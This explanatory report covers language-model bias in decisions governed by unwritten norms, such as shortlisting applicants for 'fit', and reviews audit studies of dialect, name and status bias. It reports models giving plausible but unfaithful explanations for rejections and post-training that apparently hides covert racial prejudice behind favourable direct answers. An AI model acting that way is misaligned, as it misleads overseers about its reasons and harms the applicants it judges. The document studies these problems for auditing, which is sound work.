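# Bias of Language Models in Decisions Governed by Unwritten Norms

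## What is a norm-governed decision, and what counts as bias in one?

Language models are computer programs that read and produce text. Organisations now use them to make or advise on decisions about people, such as which job applicants to interview or whose request for help to meet first. For many of these decisions, no law or handbook fixes the right answer. People making them rely on a shared sense of what is suitable, deserving, reasonable or polite. A model that takes over such a decision also applies preferences it acquired in training, which researchers treat as a form of bias. These preferences are harder to detect than ordinary errors because there is often no correct answer to compare the model's decision with.

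### Rules, standards and unwritten norms

If the law requires a shop to clear any spill within three minutes, anyone with a watch can tell whether the staff complied. Lawyers call this requirement a rule, because it fixes its conditions in advance. If the law instead requires the staff to clear the spill "within a reasonable time", the requirement is a standard. It is also written in the statute, but it leaves its content to judgment, so one judge may decide that eight minutes was too long on a busy Saturday and another may disagree. Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco (2026), in *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots*, use a grocery spill to show how much a standard leaves open. "Reasonable" could refer to the time that most shops take or the time that they ought to take, and the two may differ.

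Kaplow's *Rules Versus Standards* (1992) is the classic economic account of this choice. Lawmakers have to work out that three minutes is the right limit, but they do so only once, before anyone slips. A standard takes less effort to write, but each shopkeeper then has to work out what it requires, and a judge has to work it out again after an accident. People are also more likely to obey the law when they can easily find out what it requires, which favours rules. However, rules cover some cases they should not and miss others. A three-minute limit is harsh on a shop with a burst pipe and lenient on one with oil at the top of a staircase.

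An unwritten norm is a shared expectation about proper conduct or merit that guides decisions although nobody has written it down. Kelly, Westra and Setman (2025) note that norms can influence behaviour without being codified. Because nobody enacted such a norm, there is no simple way to repeal it. *Social Norms* (2011), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an influential account in which people follow a norm because they expect others to follow it and believe that others think they should follow it too.

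Shortlisting job applicants by "fit" shows how an unwritten norm works. The advert may mention fit as a very loose standard, but its meaning depends on how the people who already work there understand it. It might mean working well without supervision or liking the same jokes, and a new manager learns which by watching who gets hired. A norm-governed decision is one settled by a standard or an unwritten norm rather than by a rule. Most hiring involves both rule-governed and norm-governed decisions. For example, a delivery firm can check driving licences against a rule and then choose among the licensed drivers by fit.

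### Language models and intrinsic bias

A language model is a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers. Its basic task is to estimate which word comes next in a text. Developers train it in two stages. In pre-training, they run it over an enormous collection of writing and adjust the numbers whenever it predicts badly. This gives it a broad command of language and facts, but at this stage it only continues text. In post-training, developers shape it into an assistant that behaves in approved ways. They show it examples of good answers, score the answers it produces, and adjust it to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody has to define "fit" at either stage, because the model absorbs patterns from how people have used the word.

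Language models appeal to institutions largely because they can be given a standard to apply. Conventional software can apply only a rule, because someone must state its conditions in advance. A language model accepts the whole case in ordinary words, together with an instruction such as "choose the applicants who fit best", and returns an answer within seconds. It could therefore reduce the cost of judging every case afresh, which Kaplow assigned to standards. Patel and colleagues make the same point about courts, where models that track human judgment could save much of the time and expense of litigation. They quote a US appeals judge, Kevin Newsom, who first thought it ludicrous to use a model in interpreting legal texts but by 2024 had moved to a firm "maybe". The University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* describes a lecture in which the legal scholar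 Eric Posner examined how models already influence legal decisions. He thought them unlikely to replace human judges soon. Replacing judgment is not simple. *JusticeAxis* (Tu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that models that misjudge criminal cases may fall back on the statute's default outcome or argue from grounds the record does not support.

Intrinsic bias is a systematic preference that a model brings from its training to a task whose instructions do not ask for it. If a model told to pick the best office manager tends to pick men, and nothing in the instructions mentions men, the preference came with the model. Resnik (2025), in *Large Language Models Are Biased Because They Are Large Language Models*, offers a way to make the idea exact. Let P(o) be the probability that a decision-maker gives output o before seeing the case, and P(o | a) the probability after seeing case a. Then

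B = 1 / D( P(o | a) ‖ P(o) )

where D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities are identical and grows as they move apart. A manager who rejects everybody whatever their CVs contain has a divergence of zero and so an infinite bias.

Bias in this sense is not yet a fault, since every useful decision-maker starts with some expectations. For harmful bias Resnik compares two decisions about the same case, one that draws on everything the model takes from the input and one that leaves out whatever it would be improper to use, such as race. (Resnik writes this measure as an inverse too. That would make it largest when race changes nothing, so the plain divergence seems the better match for the idea.)

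No formula can determine which information is improper to use. Resnik gives the example of the word "nurse". Nurses are healthcare workers, they often wear blue at work, and they are likely to wear a dress to a formal occasion. Yet a party guest who assumed that the women in dresses were more likely to be nurses than the men in suits would give offence, even though the statistics support the assumption. Pre-training captures only how often words occur together, which gives a model no basis for telling acceptable inferences from unacceptable ones.

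Specialists also use "intrinsic" in an older and narrower sense. Early language software stored each word as a list of numbers, called an embedding, and researchers checked whether the numbers for "she" were closer to those for certain occupations than the numbers for "he" were. They called this intrinsic bias because it was inside the model. Extrinsic bias appeared in a task, for instance as a higher error rate for one gender. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* (2020) found that the two did not correlate for one widely used embedding test.

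The boundary has since become less clear. *Bias in Language Models* (Lum, Anthis and colleagues, 2024) describes how researchers began to count word probabilities as intrinsic, and later any test run before fine-tuning (extra training for a particular task). The same question-answering test can now count as either kind. *Fairness Definitions in Language Models Explained* (Doan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) adds that outsiders cannot inspect the internals of most large models, so the old pair of terms does not simply apply to them. Someone who audits a shortlisting model usually sees only its decisions. An unrequested preference in those decisions is intrinsic bias in the broad sense, whether or not anyone can locate it inside the network.

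### Three yardsticks and one shortlist

A hypothetical architecture firm needs an office manager. Its advert asks for three years of office work, bookkeeping experience, and "a good fit with our team". Ten women and ten men apply. The firm gives a language model the twenty CVs and asks for six names. Eleven applicants, six women and five men, meet the first two requirements, which anyone can check. One of them, Maria, ran an office for five years and then spent four years caring for a parent. Was the model's decision to leave her off the list biased?

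The first thing to check is **consistency**, which means that the decision stays the same when an irrelevant trait changes. An auditor changes the applicant from Maria to Mark, leaves the rest of the CV the same, and resubmits it. This is a paired audit, which gives a model two cases that differ in only one trait and compares its decisions. The model leaves Mark off the shortlist too, and keeps doing so when the auditor repeats the test, so the name and gender made no difference. When the auditor restores Maria and removes the four-year gap, the model shortlists her.

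The gap decided the outcome, but the audit cannot show whether that was wrong. The firm may hold that a gap matters because bookkeeping software changes. A critic may answer that women do more of the caring, so penalizing the gap in effect penalizes women. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* describes the same dispute over loans. If a bank turns down a Black applicant with a lower income than a white applicant, some would say the two cases are not alike. Others regard unequal income as part of what race is in an unequal society, so for them the cases may be alike. Some philosophers go further and doubt that anyone can change a person's race or sex on paper and hold all else equal, because these categories consist partly of the things that go with them. Even if they are wrong, someone has to decide which traits should have no effect on the decision before a paired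 audit, which measures a trait's effect very well, can be used to identify bias.

**Agreement** means that the decision matches the judgments of the people concerned. The firm shows the CVs to its twelve employees, and nine would leave Maria off too, so the model has captured what "fit" means at this firm. But if the firm has always recruited through friends of its young staff, the nine votes may reflect the same habit that keeps people like Maria out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social norms gives discriminatory norms against women and minorities as standard examples of harmful norms, and agreement with such a norm counts against a decision.

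It also matters whether people are asked what they would do themselves or what they think others would do. The same entry cites interviews in which every landlord was willing to let a flat to an unmarried couple but estimated that only half of other landlords would be. A model that matched the landlords' own views would accept the couple, but one that matched what they believed the prevailing norm to be might not.

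The applicants and the firm's clients also have a stake, not just the employees. In law, the right reference group depends on the question. *The Generative Reasonable Person* (2025) separates legal tests that ask what ordinary people believe, as in cases about misleading advertising, from tests that are normative by design, such as constitutional ones, where the law's values can override the majority's view. Surveys can settle the first kind of test, but agreement with the public is at most one consideration in the second.

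**Adherence to stated criteria** seems safer because the institution has committed itself to them, but they may not settle the decision. Maria and ten other applicants have the years of office work and the bookkeeping, and there are six places. The written criteria remove the other nine applicants but give no way of choosing among these eleven, which is the part of the task the firm wanted help with. If the advert had asked for someone who could calm an angry client on the telephone, an auditor could at least look for evidence of that in the CVs, but "fit" is too vague to check this way. A stated criterion can also be unjust, as "no career gaps" would be, even if a model applies it perfectly.

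A decision can do well on two of these measures and badly on the third. A lottery among the eleven qualified applicants would be consistent under any change of name or gender and would break no written criterion, but nobody at the firm would call it choosing for fit. A model that copied the nine employees would agree with most of the staff and respect the advert, but it might still lower Mark's rating if he were changed to Maria.

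### Equal treatment and equal outcomes

Suppose the model passed over every qualified applicant with a gap of more than a year, which removed four women and one man. The remaining two women and four men fill the six places. The model has given equal treatment in the narrow sense, because like cases get the same decision whatever their protected attributes (traits such as race, gender or age on which the law restricts different treatment). But it selected 20% of the women who applied and 40% of the men, so it has not produced equal outcomes across groups, which would require selecting the same share of each. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy likens the equal outcomes criterion to disparate impact, the concept in US law that concerns unequal effects on groups.

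*On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019) argues that individual and group fairness do not fundamentally conflict and that the apparent conflict rests on a misconception. In the firm's case, both depend on whether a gap spent caring should count against an office manager. If it should not, the four women and the man were like the people the model chose, and the model treated like cases differently.

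Other well-known measures of fairness compare errors across groups, and they mostly can't be used here. They became famous through a dispute over COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending for US courts. Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at the same rate, but among those who did not reoffend, Black defendants had more often received a high-risk score. Computer scientists then showed that when groups reoffend at different rates, an imperfect predictor cannot in general equalise both of these rates across the groups. Errors could be counted in that case because the courts could see who reoffended. The firm will never find out how Maria would have fitted in, so nobody can count the model's errors about her or anyone else it turned away.

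### Why missing criteria hide unfairness and false explanations

The firm asks the model why it left Maria out, and the model replies that she has less experience with clients than the others. This explanation is plausible, since it is true of her CV and a sensible recruiter might say the same. A faithful explanation names the factors that changed the decision. To test whether this one is faithful, the auditor adds two years of client work to the CV, and the model still leaves Maria out. It includes her only when the auditor removes the gap in her CV. Resnik makes the general point in a footnote that the answer a system gives when asked why it did something need not have any connection with why it did it. Experiments can measure how often plausible explanations are unfaithful.

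If the job had required a driving licence, a false explanation would have been easy to expose. Anyone could check whether Maria had a licence, and if the firm hired someone without one, it broke its own rule. An explanation based on "fit" is harder to disprove. Applicants differ in dozens of ways, so anyone who wants a respectable reason for a rejection can find one that is accurate, if incomplete. The vagueness of "fit" also makes an unfair decision hard to challenge, because the rejected applicant cannot point to a requirement that they met and the successful applicant did not.

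People exploit this without necessarily lying. In the three experiments of *Constructed Criteria*, participants assessed male and female applicants for gender-stereotyped jobs. They redefined the job's requirements to match whatever credentials the candidate of the favoured gender had, but did not misjudge the applicants' strengths. Each explanation, read alone, would have cited a real qualification. The discrimination disappeared when participants committed to hiring criteria before learning the applicant's gender.

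## Where do these biases come from?

A language model gets its first preferences from its pre-training text, and post-training then modifies them. When someone asks the model to decide a case, the wording of the request affects how much of what it learned shows up in the answer. Bias can enter or fade at any of these steps. It can also disappear from the model's direct answers while still affecting its decisions.

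### What writers leave out

People rarely write down what they take for granted. A news story about a woman who runs a company may call her a "female CEO", while a story about a man just calls him the CEO. Linguists call the version with the extra word marked and the plain version unmarked. American writers also tend to mention race mainly for people who are not white. This mismatch between how often things occur and how often people write about them is called reporting bias.

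People tend to write about the unusual more than the ordinary, which particularly affects unwritten norms. Hardly anyone writes that dinner guests should stay out of their host's fridge, but somebody may complain online about a guest who didn't. A model has to learn the norm from such complaints, so its training text may describe guests who break the norm more often than guests who follow it.

Reporting bias can also spoil tests for bias. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) studied paired audits that use templates, which are sentences with a blank for the name of a group. They filled the blanks with six racial or ethnic groups. One set of templates contained remarks about a group's heritage or culture, and another contained short statements about a person. For a third set, they added a group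 to job descriptions from Wikipedia, changing a cartoonist to a White cartoonist, for example. Models labeled each sentence negative, neutral or positive. Unlike shortlisting by fit, this task has a right answer, which is the same whichever group fills the blank.

The researchers counted how often a model wrongly called a positive or neutral sentence negative. They then compared each group's rate of such errors with the average:

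gap for a group = error rate for that group − average error rate across the groups

A gap above zero suggests the model is biased against the group. The researchers trained models from four families (RoBERTa, OPT, Llama and Mistral) to do the labelling, five times each, and also asked six models the question directly, without extra training.

Surprisingly, the models seemed to be prejudiced against white people. On the heritage and culture sentences, most of the specially trained models labeled harmless remarks about white people negative significantly more often than average, and all of them were less likely than average to wrongly label remarks about white people positive. Averaged over the three sets, the gap between the groups with the highest and lowest rates of wrongly negative labels ranged from 2 percentage points for Llama-3-8B to almost 21 for Llama-2-13B. The white group had either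 the highest or the lowest rate in 58% of comparisons for wrongly negative labels and in all comparisons for wrongly positive ones.

Kohankhaki and colleagues think the test itself is at fault. Writers usually call a white cartoonist just a "cartoonist", so "White cartoonist" is an unusual phrase, and models make odd errors on unusual text. The pattern also appeared without the extra training, which suggests it comes from pre-training, and the researchers saw similar irregularities for the gender and sexuality groups that writers usually leave unstated. This is still a conjecture. Confirming it would require training a model from scratch on text that names every group equally often, which would be very expensive.

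If they are right, an auditor who changes "Black" to "White" in a sentence changes both the group and how strange the sentence is. Adding a version that names no group helps separate the two effects, though a plain "CEO" does not refer only to white CEOs. Swapping Maria for Mark avoids the strange phrasing, but first names and surnames can suggest class and background as well as gender or race.

### Appropriateness as pattern completion

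Word frequencies alone do not explain how a model gets from text to a decision about what is proper. Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, proposed one theory of that step in *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (2024) and developed it further in *A Theory of Appropriateness That Accounts for Norms of Rationality* (2026). It is mainly a theory of people, but it treats a person as someone with a language model in their head. In this theory, people act by predictive pattern completion, meaning they continue the present situation in the way their past experience makes likely. They behave as if they had asked what kind of situation this is, what kind of person they are, and "what does a person such as I do in a situation such as this?"

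For example, Alice is hungry, likes apples, and sees an apple and a banana on the table. The likely continuation is that she eats the apple. If she remembers that her friend Bob asked her to save it for him, she probably eats the banana. If there is a plate instead of the banana, she knows without being told that she can't eat the plate.

Bob's request and Alice's knowledge of plates illustrate two ways of storing guidance. Explicit norms, which people can state in words, work through the context when someone remembers or reads the instruction and acts on it. Implicit norms, such as how close to stand to another person, are hard to put into words and are stored in the network itself. Accumulated precedent keeps a convention going. The theory makes this precise by imagining replacing a fraction *f* of a person's remembered cases of one action with another action. The larger *f* is, the more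 likely the person becomes to take the new action.

The theory predicts that a model picking applicants for "fit" will continue the pattern of who got picked in the text it learned from, even without hostility towards anyone. An instruction to ignore gender should work as Bob's request does, by changing the context while the precedents stay in the network. The theory also predicts unreliable explanations. Leibo and colleagues argue that people often infer reasons for an action after they have taken it, by completing the pattern again. The false explanation about Maria's experience with clients could have arisen this way.

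Absorbing norms from text also has advantages. In 2016, AI safety researchers worried about how to tell a cleaning robot that it may throw away a stray sweet wrapper but not a stray phone. Leibo and colleagues point out that language models can already identify which of the two probably belongs to somebody. But a model learns good and harmful norms in the same way. According to the theory, the content of norms is largely arbitrary and harmful norms can persist, so a network that reproduces precedent will reproduce those too. The theory does not predict the size of any particular bias, or which precedent a model will follow when its training text contains several.

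Earlier research found evidence that pre-training alone leaves traces of norms in a model. In *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*, Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google model that predates chatbots. They converted questions such as "Should I lie?" into lists of numbers called embeddings and found the direction along which these varied most. An action's position along this "moral direction" gave it a score between −1 and 1. The scores correlated strongly with yes-or-no answers from 29 students (r = 0.78, where 1 is a perfect match) and from 234 people online (r = 0.79). Some scores differed strikingly from people's answers. The online group overwhelmingly approved of eating meat, for example, but it scored −0.6, the same as stealing. When the researchers used randomly chosen verbs to find the direction, the correlation fell to moderate or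 vanished, so the result depended partly on their choice of actions.

### What post-training changes and what it leaves

Post-training clearly affects how models answer direct questions about groups. *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested OpenAI's GPT-4 on several standard bias tests. In one example, the model reads about two unemployed people, one Black and one white, and is asked which of them did not work hard enough to keep their job. When the text gave too little information to answer questions like this, GPT-4 correctly said so 98% of the time.

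*Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues, 2024) had already shown how much such tests can miss. The researchers adapted the matched guise technique from sociolinguistics, in which listeners hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English, such as a tweet that begins "I be so happy", and others in standard American English. Without mentioning race, they measured how strongly each model associated the writer of each text with various adjectives. In a separate test, they asked the models about African Americans by name.

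GPT-4's top five adjectives for African Americans were passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic and brilliant. For people who wrote in African American English, they were suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude and ignorant. Hofmann and colleagues call the first set of attitudes overt and the second covert. They compared both with surveys of American stereotypes that psychologists ran between 1933 and 2012. The overt attitudes most resembled those of 2012, while the covert ones were closest to those of 1933 and even more negative. The models also matched speakers of the dialect with less prestigious jobs, and in a hypothetical murder trial they chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in African American English.

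The gap between overt and covert attitudes was widest in models trained with human feedback, a form of post-training guided by people's ratings of answers. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training teaches models to conceal their racism. The results also fit a simpler explanation, which is that post-training rewards good answers to questions that are recognisably about race. A tweet in dialect doesn't look like such a question, so the older associations still affect how models respond to it. Under either explanation, a good score on direct questions is weak evidence of how a model will treat an applicant's own writing.

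Post-training may even worsen bias against some groups. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites findings that the filters developers use to clean training text remove a disproportionate amount of African American English, which makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections. It also cites findings that reward models, which score a model's answers during post-training, often give higher scores to standard English. Training does not always push a bias in the same direction, since the group favoured in hiring has changed between model generations.

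In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) ran a newer dialect test on Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-class model, all from 2024. They used 2,019 tweets in African American English, each paired with a standard English version. The models rated the tweets from 1 to 5 on 12 traits such as intelligence, rudeness and laziness. When the models saw one tweet at a time, they generally rated the standard version more favourably, but most differences were small to moderate. The differences grew when the models saw both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect size rose by 52%.

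The researchers then told the models which dialect each tweet was in. In side-by-side ratings, this made the differences larger for two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues present this as contrary to Hofmann and colleagues' results, which suggested that bringing the subject into the open might help. The conflict is only partial, because Hofmann and colleagues named a group of people, whereas the newer study named a way of writing. A model could have learned to speak well of African Americans and still treat their dialect as bad prose. This would fit with the one-at-a-time ratings, where the largest differences were on articulation, incoherence and unsophistication, while ratings of determination hardly changed. This explanation is incomplete, though, because Hofmann and colleagues had found evidence that a general dislike of non-standard English did not explain their results. The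 effect also varies between models. In further tests on other Llama models, comparing unlabelled tweets side by side did not consistently increase the bias.

### Word associations and choices between two people

Bai and colleagues wanted a test that needs only a model's answers, so it would work on commercial models. They based it on the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists time how quickly people pair groups with pleasant or unpleasant words. They tested eight models: GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, two versions of Anthropic's Claude 3, and four open models from the Llama family. All had been post-trained with human feedback. The tests used more than 33,000 prompts to cover 21 stereotypes about race, gender, religion and health.

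In the word association test, the model receives two names or group labels and a shuffled list of words, and writes one of the two labels next to each word. Call the labels *a* and *b*, and let *A* and *B* be the words that the stereotype links to each. If *N*(*a*, *A*) is the number of *A* words that the model gave to *a*, and so on, then

bias = N(a, A) / [N(a, A) + N(a, B)] + N(b, B) / [N(b, A) + N(b, B)] − 1

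The first fraction is the share of *a*'s words that fit the stereotype, and the second is the same share for *b*. The score is 1 if every word fits the stereotype, 0 if there is no pattern, and −1 if every word goes against it.

In one published example, GPT-4 sorted seven humanities words and seven science words between "girl" and "boy". It gave "girl" five humanities words plus biology and chemistry, and gave "boy" five science words plus philosophy and history. The score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or about 0.43. In another, it assigned all eight pleasant words to "white" and all eight unpleasant words to "black", which gives the maximum score of 1.

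On average, the models showed stereotyped associations for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, the exceptions being Asian and Hispanic names. The effects were strongest for race. On sexual orientation, the models leaned in favour of gay people. Larger models tended to show stronger associations. Bai and colleagues suggest that post-training may have erased associations from small models while large ones had enough capacity to keep them, but they did not test this.

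The relative decision test turns each association into a choice. For instance, the model writes short profiles of Julia and Ben, a married couple running two workshops, one on weddings and one on management, and then suggests who should lead which. Neither answer is wrong on its own, which makes this a small norm-governed decision. But over many trials, an unbiased model should assign Julia the wedding workshop half the time. The models made significantly stereotyped choices for 19 of the 21 stereotypes here too, although these biases were weaker than the associations. Post-training did show some effect, because the models refused to answer about 20% of the decision prompts but never refused to sort a list of words.

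Much of GPT-4's bias went away when the researchers asked it yes-or-no questions about one person at a time instead of having it compare two people. It approved of women studying science 91% of the time and of women studying humanities 100% of the time. This agrees with what Kondapally and colleagues later found for dialect. People who give feedback during post-training often choose the better of two answers, and Bai and colleagues suggest that this may strengthen biases that appear in comparisons, though this is still a guess.

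To test whether associations predict decisions, the researchers had GPT-4 do both tasks and fitted a statistical model to the results. A one-point rise in the association score multiplied the odds of a stereotyped decision by about 2.68 (the coefficient was 0.986), which is a substantial link. If the chance of a stereotyped decision were 50% at a score of 0, it would be about 73% at a score of 1. An association measure based on embeddings predicted the decisions less well.

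The link may be weaker in practice, for two reasons. The decisions used the same content as the word lists, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge, so a model that had paired Julia with weddings then had to decide about Julia and a wedding workshop. GPT-4 also did both tasks in a single prompt, so its word list was in the context when it made the decision. Because GPT-4 completes patterns, it may simply have stayed consistent with what it had just written.

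### Does an association predict a decision?

Earlier research was much more discouraging. *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias* deliberately made embeddings more or less biased, built language software on top of them, and tested whether the software's errors changed to match. The tests covered hundreds of models trained in English and Spanish, either to work out whom a pronoun refers to or to detect hate speech. Bias in the embeddings and bias in the software rose and fell together in a handful of conditions, but in most the correlation was absent or negative.

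Later work suggests that mismatched measurements were part of the problem. *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings* (2024) repeated the analysis but took the words for the embedding test from the task itself, so that both measures concerned the same bias. The correlation became moderate to high for pronouns and stayed close to zero for hate speech. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) did the reverse with a measure that had predicted bias in a task well. When the measure was computed on texts other than the task's own, the correlation fell to near zero (r² = 0.025). In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), some measures tracked a model's bias on a set of biographies much more closely than others did. Bai and colleagues deliberately matched their two tests closely, which helps explain why they found a link where others had not.

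*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) tested newer models and found almost no link between the status they associated with surnames and their decisions about candidates, even though both measures used the same names. The study gave eight models, including Claude Sonnet 5, Gemini 3.6 Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini, Chilean surnames, some of which suggest an elite background. To measure association, it had each model divide 100 points among levels of university prestige and types of school for a given surname. To measure decisions, it had the models score invented candidates for academic places, jobs, research fellowships and legal aid, and changed only the name. It also included rare surnames without elite connotations to check that the models were reacting to status and not just to an unusual name.

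The associations were strong. Seven of the eight models gave significantly more high-status points to elite surnames than to common ones, and all eight gave them more than they gave to the rare surnames. But the decisions hardly changed:

| Model | Extra high-status points for elite surnames | Effect on decision scores (standard deviations) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 62.1 | 0.000 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 53.6 | +0.002 |
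| GPT-5.4 Mini | 40.8 | −0.049 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 7.0 | +0.095 |

For five models, the study showed that any effect was smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation. Llama 4 Maverick had one of the weakest associations and the largest tilt towards elite names, though even that was small. Across the eight models, the correlation between association and decision was 0.201, but eight models are too few to rule out a real relationship. A planned repeat in English never ran because the project had passed its spending limit of $6.75.

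The same study shows how post-training can hide an association without removing it. When the instructions allowed a model to say that a surname was not enough information, four of the eight models declined every time, including GPT-5.4 Mini, which had favoured elite surnames by 41 points when it had to answer.

Bai and colleagues and Abdullah X may both be right, because they tested models in very different situations. The model had to choose between Julia and Ben without any relevant qualifications for either. The Chilean candidates were scored one at a time, with four kinds of relevant evidence for each. Most of those prompts also included weights for the evidence, but removing the weights did not produce a reliable preference for elite names, so their absence is not enough to bring out the bias. The forced comparison is a more likely explanation, because two other experiments found more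 bias in comparisons. However, the studies also used different models and stereotypes, and nobody has yet varied these differences one at a time.

Shortlisting for "fit" has features of both. The CVs contain plenty of evidence, as in the Chilean test, but the written criteria cannot separate the eleven qualified applicants, so an association can more easily decide the outcome. Auditors can use association scores to choose which traits to test in shortlisting, but they still need to test the decision itself. A low score does not show that a model is unbiased, since GPT-4 described African Americans very positively and still judged people harshly for writing in their dialect.

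## What do models prefer when they screen job applicants?

Employers often have to choose among applicants who all meet the written requirements, and many then go by a shared sense of who belongs. For *Hiring as Cultural Matching*, Rivera (2012) interviewed 120 people who hired for elite American investment banks, law firms and consulting firms, and spent nine months observing recruitment at one firm. The firms required interviewers to assess fit, and interviewers named it as one of their three most important criteria. More than half ranked it first at the interview stage, above analytical thinking and communication.

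They mostly used "fit" to mean how a person spent their time outside work. About four-fifths used some version of an "airplane test", asking themselves whether they would enjoy being stranded at an airport with the candidate. They justified this by saying that colleagues spent long nights together, new staff could learn the work on the job, and people who resembled their colleagues would be less likely to leave.

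Rivera also showed recruiters invented CVs. One was for Blake, who had good enough grades, relevant experience and a liking for lacrosse, squash and rowing. A hiring manager at a law firm that prided itself on being "rough and tumble" turned Blake down because of the sports, while a manager at an upmarket investment bank picked him because of them. The CVs differed in several ways at once, so these reactions illustrate how recruiters reason but do not measure the effect of lacrosse. Elite firms also filter applicants by university first, which probably gives them more room to choose by personal taste than most employers have.

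Neither manager broke a rule, because no rule covered lacrosse. A model screening applicants for such firms would need information about which kind of firm it was working for. Without it, the model has to rely on what it learned in training about suitable applicants.

### How a paired audit works

Researchers developed the paired audit by testing whether an applicant's name affected human employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan, in *Are Emily and Greg More Employable Than Lakisha and Jamal?* (2004), used birth records to find first names that were much more common among either Black or White Americans. They then asked people in Chicago what race each name suggested. They dropped Maurice and Jerome, which were distinctively Black names in the records, because many people did not identify them as Black.

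Next they sent nearly 5,000 CVs in reply to more than 1,300 job adverts in Boston and Chicago. Each advert usually got two stronger and two weaker CVs, and one of each had a Black name. Applicants with White names received one callback for about every 10 CVs, and those with Black names received one for about every 15. A White name increased callbacks as much as eight extra years of experience would. Better credentials also helped applicants with White names more than those with Black names.

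CVs sent to the same employer had to differ, since identical ones would have looked suspicious. Each CV got its name at random, so these differences evened out over thousands of applications.

Kline, Rose and Walters, in *Systemic Discrimination Among Large U.S. Employers* (2022), repeated the experiment with more than 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest US companies. They sent four pairs of applications to each job, and employers contacted 24% of the applicants within 30 days. A Black name lowered the chance of contact by 2.1 percentage points. The most discriminatory fifth of companies accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. There was no significant gender gap on average because some companies favoured men and others favoured women.

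Auditing a model is easier than auditing a human recruiter. A researcher can submit the same CV under two names thousands of times, and because each request starts afresh, earlier submissions don't affect the model's later answers.

### Fourteen models and 24,024 pairs

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this audit on 14 models that eight developers released between May 2023 and April 2026. They took 6,006 real US adverts for entry-level jobs and created four pairs of applicants for each advert, 24,024 pairs in total. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a Black-coded name (one distinctive of Black Americans) and the other a White-coded name.

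The researchers instructed each model to act as a hiring manager and answer only "yes" or "no" to whether the applicant should get a telephone interview. They set every model to give its most likely answer and switched off written reasoning in GPT-5.4-mini. The prompt gave the employer's name, the job title, the location and the date of the advert, but no list of requirements. The model therefore had to use its own idea of a suitable applicant, which makes this a clear example of a decision governed by unwritten norms.

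If both applicants in a pair get the same answer, the pair provides no evidence of a preference. Let *b* be the number of pairs in which only the White-coded applicant got a "yes", and *c* the number in which only the Black-coded applicant did. Then

race gap = (b − c) / number of pairs

For GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from May 2023, *b* was 953 and *c* was 443, so the gap was (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points in favour of White-coded names.

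McNemar's test measures how surprising such a lopsided split would be if the model had no overall preference. In that case each of the 1,396 pairs with different answers would be like a coin toss, and about 698 should fall on each side. The statistic is

χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = 509² / 1,396 ≈ 185.6

where subtracting 1 corrects for the fact that counts are whole numbers. Luck alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and above 6.63 only 1% of the time, so 185.6 is far outside what luck could explain. The test treats every pair as independent, although four pairs share each advert. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole adverts 2,000 times, which put the gap between 1.82 and 2.43 points.

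The table shows the gaps for all 14 models. A positive number means the model favoured White-coded or male names, and a negative number means it favoured Black-coded or female names.

| Model | Race gap (points) | Race pairs with different answers | Gender gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | 5.8% | +1.92 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | 7.4% | +0.11 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −0.16 | 3.7% | −0.53 |
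| GPT-oss-120b | −0.16 | 11.7% | −0.68 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | −0.35 | 9.5% | −5.80 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | 8.1% | −0.03 |
| Grok-4.1-fast | −0.40 | 6.9% | no result |
| GPT-4o-mini | −0.61 | 3.8% | −1.85 |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | 2.3% | −0.18 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | −0.70 | 4.1% | −0.41 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | 9.2% | −2.12 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | −1.04 | 5.6% | −0.63 |
| GLM-5.1 | −1.60 | 5.9% | −0.67 |
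| Llama-3.1-8B | −3.01 | 15.2% | −0.84 |

Of the 14 models tested, only GPT-3.5-turbo favoured White-coded names. Seven clearly favoured Black-coded names, by 0.61 to 3.01 points. Gemini-2.5-flash and Grok-4.1-fast also leaned towards Black-coded names, but their results were not statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested. The other four showed no detectable gap.

The gender test used 48,048 pairs and 13 models. Ten models favoured women, two showed no gap, and GPT-3.5-turbo, again the exception, favoured men by 1.92 points. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gap, 5.80 points. It approved only a quarter of applicants overall, roughly 28% of the women and 22% of the men.

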